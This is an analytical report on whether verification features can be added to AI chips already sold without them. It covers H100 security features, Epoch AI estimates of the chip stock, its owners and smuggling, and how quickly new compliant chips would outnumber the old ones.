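# AI chips already sold without monitoring, and whether verification can be added to them

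## Why do chips already sold matter to a later agreement on AI?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most accelerators now in use are graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Google has its own line, the TPU, and AMD, Amazon, Intel and Huawei sell or use competing designs. To add up different chips, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, a GPU Nvidia announced in 2022.

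A typical H100 server holds eight of these GPUs alongside ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and network cards. Cables and switches join many servers into a cluster, and a data centre houses one or more clusters and supplies their power and cooling. Training a leading model takes a large cluster working as one machine for weeks. For example, Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, enough to fill 2,000 such servers (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

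### Why agreements centre on chips

Suppose several states agree to test every powerful new model for its usefulness in building weapons of mass destruction, and to hold back any model that fails. Each state would want to know that the others were complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that without verification, states may refuse to limit themselves at all, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. But a verifier cannot ask for test results on a model it does not know exists, and people can copy models, data and algorithms almost without trace.

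Chips are relatively easy to track. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists the three properties of computing power usually cited in the literature: it is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity; excludable, because governments can restrict who buys advanced chips; and quantifiable, because arithmetic operations can be counted. The supply chain is also narrow. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that a small number of allied countries could together require new features on all cutting-edge AI chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also treats computing hardware as one of the most promising places to check what AI developers do.

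A compute regime is a set of rules on AI development that authorities enforce by tracking or monitoring AI chips. The owner runs the chips, and a verifier seeks evidence of how the owner uses them. Baker and colleagues limit their version to large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, which excludes gaming computers and small university clusters. Their verifier must confirm that the owner has described its declared large-scale uses accurately and has no undeclared ones.

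Chips already sold make both tasks harder. The owner of a declared cluster may be unable to prove what the cluster has been used for, and other chips may have been moved to an undeclared site. Laws can cover installed chips without solving either problem. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a US export rule of November 2026 that can require a new authorisation when a foreign data centre changes who uses its existing chips. The rule depends heavily on the data centre's own records of its customers.

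In this report, "legacy stock" means all AI chips sold before verification features became standard, which number in the millions. A "retrofit" is any attempt to add verification to one of these chips after sale, through software, firmware or extra equipment.

### The security features of one H100 server

When an operator switches on an H100 server, the first code to run is firmware, the low-level code stored on a device that controls how its hardware starts and runs. The GPUs, the network cards and the baseboard management controller (a small extra computer that lets staff monitor the machine remotely) each have their own firmware. The operating system loads next, along with the driver, a program on the CPU that passes work to the GPUs and translates it into instructions they can execute. An owner can alter or replace ordinary software fairly easily, but replacing firmware is much harder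 if the chip has the right protections.

Those protections depend on digital signatures. Nvidia holds a secret number, the signing key, and uses it to compute a signature for each firmware release. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the signing key can make a new one. Secure boot checks the signature at start-up, so the H100 will run only firmware with a valid one. The operating system checks drivers in a similar way, using a code-signing certificate to identify the signer. The driver check is weaker for a verifier because an owner who controls the operating system can often turn it off.

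A valid signature shows who made the firmware but not whether it is current. If version 7 adds a reporting function that version 6 lacked, the owner of a chip with secure boot alone could reinstall version 6, which still has a genuine Nvidia signature. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter in secure memory. Once the counter is at 6, the chip runs only firmware numbered above 6.

All of this happens inside the machine, where a distant verifier cannot see it. Remote attestation gives the verifier some evidence. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 during manufacture. The verifier sends the server a fresh random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number, the chip's identity, and the firmware and settings it is running. The verifier can trace the signature back to the fused key and compare the firmware with a list of approved versions. Because the random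 number changes each time, the owner cannot reuse an old report. The report describes the state of the machine but not the job it is doing, so it could confirm that a chip is a genuine H100 with approved firmware without showing whether the chip had spent the month on weather simulation or on a forbidden training run.

Confidential computing combines attestation with hardware that isolates and encrypts a workload. Commercially, it lets a hospital, for example, rent a cloud server without the provider's staff being able to read the patient records on it. The hospital releases its data only after receiving a satisfactory attestation report. Ansari considers Nvidia's version on the H100 the most relevant one for AI governance because the protection is on the accelerator itself.

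However, a compute regime would use these features against a different opponent. The hospital needs protection from a cloud provider that could lose business, while the verifier needs it from the server's owner, possibly a state, which keeps the server in its own building and can take it apart. CNAS warns that designers of the commercial versions do not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

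### Three classes of legacy chip

Chips already installed fall into three classes, based on their built-in features and who controls the signing key. These two factors determine what a verifier can do with a chip.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects data-centre chips that predate any attestation capability to stay in use for a substantial period. A verifier cannot rely on anything such a chip reports about itself, so the evidence has to come from outside the chip, such as from a network tap (a device that copies the traffic on a data-centre cable without altering it), a power meter or an inspector. Baker and colleagues think external devices could be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable, and that some insecure chips may need to be replaced.

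Some chips already sold have dormant features that an update could use, and the H100 is the standard example. CNAS found in January 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the functions that governance would need, put there for other reasons. How many older generations could be updated this way depends on what the update must do and how much work the maker will do. Nvidia has developed optional location software that uses its chips' confidential-computing functions. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the software would come first to the newer Blackwell chips, and that Nvidia was exploring ways to support Hopper, the H100's generation, and the older Ampere.

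Some chips come from a maker that would not cooperate with the verifier. On these chips, secure boot, which stops the owner from installing home-made firmware, also stops the verifier from installing its own, however capable the hardware. A Huawei accelerator under a US-led regime is an obvious candidate. Which chips fall into this class depends on the verifier, though. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could act as backdoors, and a Chinese verifier might place little weight on a report that only Nvidia's keys can authenticate. The same H100 could therefore have dormant features useful to an American verifier and a maker unacceptable to a Chinese one.

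### A dangerous reserve or a shrinking one

People who study compute regimes disagree about how much chips already sold matter. Some think a regime that covers only new chips would leave a large uncontrolled reserve. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, acknowledge this problem with their own proposal, flexHEG, which would attach a monitoring processor in a secure enclosure to each accelerator. They write that even if every new data-centre chip had to include flexHEG from some date, someone could still break the rules using the large quantities of recent chips without it.

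Long lead times make this worse. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building such hardware into all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Manufacturers would keep selling unmonitored chips during the first part of that period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic, estimating two to five years for new chips to saturate the stock and one to three years to add a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips. Replacing or retrofitting the old hardware also gets harder the more of it there is, as *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay on an online forum, points out.

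A violator may not need the whole reserve. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Meta used about eight times as many GPUs for Llama 3.

The opposing view is that growth and wear will make the reserve negligible within a few years. Gomes accepts that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity would at first lie outside any hardware regime, but calls this a genuine limitation, not a fatal one. He cites the phase-out of leaded petrol and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, which both allowed years of transition while holding new production to a stricter standard. He thinks the new capacity entering the system is what matters. According to the research institute Epoch AI, whose figures Petrie and Aarne use, total installed Nvidia computing power was growing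 about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed stock soon becomes a small share of the total.

Old hardware also fails. Meta's training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. An interruption doesn't necessarily mean a chip has died, but a covert operator without spare parts would struggle to keep a large cluster running.

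The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is weaker than it first appears. Damage to the ozone layer adds up across millions of refrigerators, so the harm shrinks as old ones go out of use. An AI agreement, however, might fail because one actor gathered a few thousand old chips in one place, even if those chips were a tiny share of the world total.

How much the chips already sold matter depends on what the agreement is meant to control. Aarne and Petrie argue that a regime need only govern the "ever-moving frontier", since whoever has the most computing power will usually have the most capable models and can use them to defend against weaker ones. If they are right, an old chip becomes less important every year. If the agreement instead sets a fixed limit on what anyone may build, old chips can still do whatever they could on the day of signing, and better algorithms let them do more. The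 agreement might also slow the construction of data centres, and Petrie and Aarne note that slower growth would lengthen the time older chips take to lose their importance.

### Where a chip is, what it computed, and whether it can run

"Adding verification" to an old chip can mean three different things, and a retrofit that achieves one may be useless for another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats location checks and licensing as separate mechanisms. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, which correspond roughly to the three aims below.

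Location is the least demanding thing to verify about a chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a trusted server at a known location sends a signal, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method requires a network connection and an identity key that the owner cannot extract. It needs no access to the owner's code or data and reveals nothing about them. Location checks therefore suit export controls, where the worry is that a chip has gone to the wrong country, but they would do little for an agreement between two states that already hold large clusters lawfully.

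Showing what a chip computed is much harder. The verifier needs evidence about the workload, combined across thousands of chips, and the owner will want to keep its models and data secret. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and pair it with a separate, mutually verified data centre that could run computations without exposing private information. The physical security needed for verification can be relatively modest. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure (one that shows signs of interference) sufficient, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes research into using specialised seals and cameras to make accelerators already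 in use tamper-evident.

Stopping a chip from computing requires control over the hardware as well as information about it. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless it holds a valid, signed and limited permit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through the circuitry of new accelerators so that no single cut could disable them all. These blocks cannot be added to a finished chip.

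Evidence of tampering is of limited use against an owner who has decided to leave the agreement openly and does not mind being caught. Petrie and Aarne therefore call for a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the controls. A remote off-switch is also harder for a state to accept politically than monitoring. Letting a verifier read a location or usage record gives up some secrecy, but an off-switch gives somebody else power over the state's computing industry, which Ansari expects many states to find unacceptable.

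## How many unmonitored AI chips exist, and who holds them?

No public register lists the world's AI chips. The most detailed figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates sales from company accounts, prices and analysts' reports. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Four months later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Perhaps only 16 million of those were running by then, because a chip can take three months or longer to get from the seller into a working data centre.

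The stock of AI chips has grown since the end of 2025, when the estimates of who owns them stop. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's supplier shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, and that the computing power sold worldwide each quarter is doubling every nine months. Figures in Voronoi's *Ranked* put sales in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If sales kept to that trend, the total would have passed 40 million by autumn 2026, though this is an extrapolation.

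### Chips or H100-equivalents?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", based on Epoch AI's ownership data. The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's own total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100-equivalents, and the paper's figure for China, 1.12 million, is too low for a count of chips. Analysts think Nvidia shipped about a million H20s, a Hopper chip for the Chinese market that is much slower than the H100, in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 450,000 Ascend chips that year. Those two products alone total more than 1.12 million chips.

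The work of a retrofit depends on the number of chips, because somebody has to update, seal or inspect each one, whereas the danger depends on their computing power. Epoch AI counts a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5 H100s, an A100 as about a third of one, and an H20 as about a seventh. Sealing a million H20s might take as much work as sealing a million B200s, but would cover about a seventeenth as much computing power.

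H100-equivalents are a rough measure. Epoch AI calculates them from manufacturers' specifications, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, and warns that real performance can differ.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but does not regularly say how many chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number from that revenue ($102.3 billion in the year to January 2025), after subtracting a few per cent for software and cloud services. It uses executives' remarks on earnings calls to split the rest between chip models, then divides each model's revenue by its likely price. For the H100 and the similar H200, it assumes an average price of $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025.

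Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given two sales totals that can be used to check this method. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China by October 2025, and Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million. He also gave a figure of 6 million for Blackwell, but he counted each GPU's two pieces of silicon separately, so the comparable number is 3 million. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million, about 15% lower.

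The TPU estimates depend on more inference, because Google does not disclose how many it buys. Google buys its TPUs from the chip designer Broadcom, which had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025. Epoch AI attributes $12–13 billion of that to Google. It then estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin, which gives a price of around $4,100 for one recent model and $6,000 for another. Dividing the spending by those prices suggests Google bought roughly two to three million TPUs that year.

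Such estimates can change a lot. Epoch AI originally inferred from satellite images and analysts' reports that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. After Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, Epoch AI (2026) cut its figure to match. Two months before that cut, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36%. For most chips, the upper bound of its 90% confidence interval is about twice the lower bound.

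Epoch AI's total leaves out gaming GPUs, Nvidia chips sold before 2022 and the products of several smaller makers, but still counts chips that have worn out or gone out of service.

### The stock by family

For each part of the stock, a verifier would want to know how many chips there are, who has them and who can sign their firmware. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, with some conversions between chips and H100-equivalents. The Ampere figure is a rough estimate from dividing Nvidia's revenue by the A100's price.

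| Family | Approximate size | Main holders | Bearing on a retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere (A100, A800) | Perhaps 1 million chips sold in 2022, worth about 300,000 H100-equivalents | Cloud companies, Chinese firms | Older security features; Nvidia signs the firmware |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | 4–4.3 million chips outside China by October 2025 | US cloud companies | Dormant attestation features; Nvidia signs |
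| Nvidia Hopper for China (H20) | About 220,000 H100-equivalents | Chinese firms | Nvidia signs, but the owner may not trust it |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2.5–3 million chips by October 2025, worth 6–7.5 million H100-equivalents | US cloud companies | First in line for Nvidia's location software |
| Google TPU | Almost 4 million H100-equivalents | Google | Designer and owner are the same company |
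| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 million chips, worth about 0.9 million H100-equivalents | Amazon | Designer and owner are the same company |
| AMD Instinct | 226,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 alone | Meta, Microsoft | AMD's cooperation needed |
| Huawei Ascend | About 1.2 million chips in 2024 and 2025 | Chinese firms | Huawei unlikely to help a US-led verifier |

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs outside China therefore account for at least half of the world's AI computing power. This makes a firmware retrofit more promising, because Nvidia alone could write and sign an update for most of the capacity that matters. Ampere, the Nvidia generation with the weakest prospects for a retrofit, accounts for only a few per cent of the total.

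A signature on the firmware of Google's TPU chips shows that Google approved it, but Google would usually also be the party under inspection. A verifier would need some way to examine the firmware itself, or evidence from outside the chip. The same is true of Amazon's chips. Google had begun to open up TPU ownership by 2026, when Broadcom planned to sell the chips directly to outside customers such as the AI company Anthropic.

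Huawei's chips are a small part of the world's stock of AI chips but a large part of China's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. The number of Ascend chips, Huawei's AI line, is uncertain. The US Commerce Department estimated Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000, while private analysts estimated 700,000 or more. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

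### Five companies own most of it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and Meta had 2.3 million. All five companies are American, so the US government could reach most of the stock by regulating them. No foreign government could do the same without US agreement.

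The companies whose work a verifier most wants to check often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all rented from cloud companies. A verifier would need access from Microsoft or Oracle to fit a network tap to the machines training OpenAI's models, but the tap would put OpenAI's secrets at risk.

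Koopmanschap and Barten divide the 20.2 million into 15.7 million that Epoch AI has traced to a named company, 1.12 million owned by companies in mainland China, and 3.36 million with other or unknown owners. The Chinese figure excludes chips held by the government, chips bought outside official channels, and chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

China's share is larger when chips are counted by location rather than by owner. Epoch AI has used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. Counting chips owned through official channels puts China's share at 5 to 6%. The two methods cover different periods and measure different things, but smuggling probably accounts for part of the gap.

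### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about 3% of the world stock and a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Court documents and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or were allegedly diverted. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators have found about a quarter of the total. This gives a median of 530,000.

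The other estimate starts with the grey market inside China, where journalists have spoken to dozens of sellers. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with an upper end of 2.3 million.

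The two estimates roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesses. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in the list of alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware through a front company. The prosecutors explicitly state in the indictment that $510 million of it reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could find only the equivalent of 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or somewhere else.

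Other estimates fall in the same range. CNAS estimated the flow in 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But the estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS work.

Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The two figures should be close. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap on this one route would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, also found diverted chips in trade and government records and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

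In November 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia late in 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Gigabyte could evidently match the servers to a sale once they were found, but its records did not prevent them from being moved, and apparently nobody raised the alarm for months. On the same day, Nvidia said it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its location software, which was then running on just over 100,000 GPUs.

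### Unknown to researchers, or hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten rightly point out that secret data centres could be running on chips nobody has traced to an owner, of which there are at least several hundred thousand and perhaps millions. But the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's "other" group are a poor estimate of how much is hidden. Epoch AI mostly calculates this figure by subtracting the chips it can assign to the largest buyers and to China from its estimate of total sales, so an error anywhere in the calculation affects it. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had added about a million H100-equivalents to the "other" group even though the chips were in the data centres of one of the industry's best-known companies.

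Most of the remaining owners are probably ordinary businesses. Epoch AI thinks the most important are "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, advertises 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and there are dozens of others. Companies that run their own models, national laboratories and government-backed computing projects also hold some of the chips. Few of these owners publish how many chips they have bought, though they have no particular reason to hide, and outside researchers cannot see their invoices.

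A government could learn much more by demanding sales records from Nvidia, delivery lists from server makers, and customs and electricity records from its own agencies. Those records would still have gaps. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so its books may not name the final user. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate of China's stock, and argues for rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

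The smuggled chips are the most hidden part of the "other" group. Nvidia sold them to buyers outside China, so they are already in the world total, and few are likely to have come from the five big cloud companies. If most of them are in the "other" group, they make up about a fifth of it on Epoch AI's central estimate, and nearly half at the top of the range. Even these chips are hidden mainly from American officials. Selling them inside China is legal, and the Chinese government may know where many of them are. If China joined an agreement, it could declare them along with the rest of its stock, though that would mean admitting how they got there.

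Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't guarantee knowing where it is. Epoch AI can name the owners of more than three-quarters of the world's stock of AI chips, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of that stock. Nvidia could not account for more than a third of Megaspeed's GPUs, even though the company was known and its imports were recorded.

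## How quickly do new chips outnumber the old ones?

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the capacity sold by the end of that year was less than a year old. If the stock kept tripling every year and every new chip had verification features, the chips already sold would make up about 11% of total capacity after two years and 4% after three.

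### The old chips' share

Suppose that from some date every new AI chip complies with a compute regime. On that date, old chips supply all of the world's capacity, K. If total capacity then grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches K × g^t after t years. The old chips still supply at most K, and less if some have failed, so their share of the total is at most 1/g^t.

If total capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, after three years it is 3.3 × 3.3 × 3.3, or about 36 times the original, and the old chips supply at most 2.8% of it. That maximum is about 8% at 2.3-fold growth and 46% at 1.3-fold growth. The old chips' share depends heavily on the growth rate, and estimates of that rate differ.

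The 2.3-fold figure is for Nvidia chips from 2019 to the end of 2024. Epoch AI started from a list of known computing clusters that covered about a fifth of Nvidia's sales, scaled it up using Nvidia's revenue, and subtracted chips that had probably failed. The 90% confidence interval is 2.2 to 2.5.

The 3.3-fold figure covers all the large chip designers since 2022, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI fitted this trend to the computing power sold each quarter, without subtracting failed chips. Sales and stock grow at the same rate when growth is steady, but growth was uneven in this period. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Epoch AI's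 *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. About 2.5 is therefore a better guide to current growth than 3.3, which was raised considerably by the exceptional growth in 2023.

Growth could slow much further. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with better chip designs contributing a factor of 1.35 and higher production a factor of 1.65. His forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 was slightly below Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. After 2027, he expected a shortage of silicon wafers to cut the growth in production to about 1.25-fold a year. If designs kept improving at the same rate, total growth would be about 1.7-fold a year.

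| Yearly growth in capacity | Basis | Old chips' share after three years | Years until old chips are a tenth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | Sales by all large designers since 2022 | 2.8% | 1.9 |
| 2.5-fold | Sales by all large designers since 2024 | 6.4% | 2.5 |
| 2.3-fold | Nvidia's installed chips, 2019 to 2024 | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| 1.7-fold | Dean's expectation after 2027 | 21% | 4.4 |
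| 1.3-fold | Roughly the gain from better designs alone | 46% | 8.8 |

In spring 2020, when Nvidia's Ampere chips first appeared in Epoch AI's data, the previous generation, Volta, supplied 93% of Nvidia's installed computing power. Three years later Volta's share was 9%, close to what the formula gives for 2.3-fold growth. The growth rate comes from the same data, so this match is not an independent test. The changeover was gradual. Customers kept installing Volta chips for months after Ampere arrived, and Volta's total capacity rose by about 40% before levelling off.

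Nvidia also kept selling its later Hopper generation after the newer Blackwell chips reached the market. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 700,000 more H100s and H200s between January and October 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the B300, a Blackwell chip launched the previous year, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share had dropped below 10%. A compute regime would still need to set a date after which manufacturers could no longer sell the old designs. Otherwise, the legacy stock would keep growing after the first compliant chips shipped.

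The formula also assumes that every maker complies. If 5% of new capacity came from a manufacturer outside the regime, unmonitored chips would still supply about 11% of the total after three years of 2.5-fold annual growth, and their share would never fall below 5%.

A country's stock of chips can also change much more slowly than the world average. If export controls stop a country from buying new Nvidia chips, its old ones remain a large part of its capacity even as they become a trivial part of the world's. Petrie and Aarne think retrofits may be especially important for such countries, because monitoring hardware built only into the newest chips would not reach them.

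Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents may understate how quickly old chips fall behind at running finished models. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. For an agreement concerned with the mass use of agents, old chips could therefore lose importance faster than the table suggests.

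### How long until old chips drop out of frontier development?

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years allows one to four years for redesigning chips and 2.7 to 3.9 years for turnover. They call the redesign figure rough. Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules, but some of their sources say a major change to a chip's architecture takes three years from design to release. The turnover period starts when the new generation launches.

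This figure is based on the Nvidia data behind the 2.3-fold growth rate. In its own summary, Epoch AI instead counts from a generation's introduction and says that the generation usually supplies less than half of Nvidia's total about four years later. Ampere, for example, appeared in spring 2020 and fell below half in early 2024, after competing with Hopper for only about a year.

Newer growth figures shorten the original estimate by only about a year at most, because faster growth doesn't reduce the time needed for redesign. At 2.3-fold growth a year, a generation that stopped selling as soon as its successor arrived would supply about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If old chips stop mattering at the frontier when they fall to those shares, they would do so after 2.5 to 3.5 years at 2.5-fold growth, and after 1.9 to 2.7 years at 3.3-fold growth. Adding the time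 for redesign gives totals of 3.5 to 7.5 years and 2.9 to 6.7 years, respectively.

Turnover is faster at the companies that matter most to a verification regime. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. At that rate, a company's original chips would supply less than 2% of its computing power after three years. However, when OpenAI stops using a rented chip, the owner can rent it to someone else.

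Petrie and Aarne's total also runs from the day a manufacturer starts work, which may not be the day an agreement is signed. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, the old chips would be out of frontier development between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted their design ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies planned huge data-centre projects between 2025 and 2030, and AI development after 2030 might still run on the hardware installed in them.

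### Growth before compliant chips ship

The formula measures time from when compliant chips start shipping. Until then, every new chip adds to the legacy stock, so growth makes the verifier's task harder. A two-year delay multiplies that stock by about 11 if it grows 3.3-fold a year, or by about six if it grows 2.5-fold.

The delay does not change the percentages in the table. Three years after the changeover, old chips would still supply 2.8% of total capacity, but that total would be 11 times larger. The delay therefore makes the problem much worse if the verifier is worried about a fixed amount of computing power in the wrong hands.

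By Epoch AI's sales estimates, chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of everything sold by the end of 2025. If every chip sold from January 2024 had been compliant, the legacy stock would therefore have fallen to roughly 8% of the total within two years, or somewhat more if chips sold before 2022 are counted. If the changeover had come a year later, in January 2025, the legacy stock would have been about 7 million H100-equivalents, more than four times as large, and about a third of the total at the end of 2025.

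The number of chips grows more slowly than their total computing power, because newer chips are more powerful. For example, Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 rose by about 65% in units but doubled in computing power, according to Epoch AI. At the 1.65-fold yearly growth in production that Dean assumed, two years of delay would leave a verifier with about 2.7 times as many old chips to seal or inspect.

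Growth at these rates cannot continue through a long delay. Four years of 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply the world's stock by almost 120. Petrie and Aarne doubt that exponential growth will last beyond 2030, because AI chips would by then use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. A slowdown would limit the number of old chips, but if it came just as compliant chips went on sale, old chips would keep a large share of the stock for much longer. The worst sequence for a verifier is a few more years of rapid growth in unmonitored chips, followed by slow growth in monitored ones.

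### What a cap on production would do

The agreement itself could also cause a slowdown. States worried about the pace of AI development might agree to limit AI chip production, which would leave fewer compliant chips to outnumber the old ones.

The stricter the cap on sales, the longer the old chips remain a large share of total capacity. When sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, all the chips sold so far equal about 1.1 years of sales at the current rate. If the agreement froze sales at that rate, the old chips would still supply about 27% of capacity after three years (1.1 divided by 4.1), compared with 6.4% if growth had continued, and their share would take almost ten years to fall to 10%. If the agreement cut sales to half the current rate, their share after three years would be about 42%, and if it cut sales to a tenth, about 78%. If production stopped altogether, the old chips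 would make up all of the world's capacity until they wore out.

A cap on the number of chips would be less restrictive than a cap on their total computing power, because manufacturers could keep improving the designs. If each year's chips were 1.35 times as powerful as the previous year's, the rate of improvement Dean used, old chips would supply about 18% of total computing power after three years of constant production.

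Turnover therefore helps least with the strictest agreements. Under a treaty that only required tests on new models, countries could let chip sales continue and wait for the old chips to become a small share of the total. Under a treaty meant to halt or slow development, they would probably have to deal with the old chips directly, or monitor them from outside, for as long as the chips worked.

Sales might also level off for commercial reasons. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres was close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and that this spending was using up most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch AI expected the stock to grow about threefold in 2026 but saw no guarantee that spending would keep growing rapidly after that. Even flat spending would add new chips every year, and each dollar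 would buy more computing power as designs improved, so the old chips' share would keep falling, but more slowly.

### How long does an AI chip last?

The lifetime of old chips matters a great deal if new ones arrive slowly or stop arriving. The evidence on physical lifetime comes mostly from two large machines. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) studied 18,688 Nvidia GPUs in the Titan supercomputer over six years and found that each GPU averaged 2.9 years between failures. During the training of Llama 3, Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures among 16,384 H100s in 54 days. That is about one failure per GPU every nine years, or about 11% of the GPUs failing in a year.

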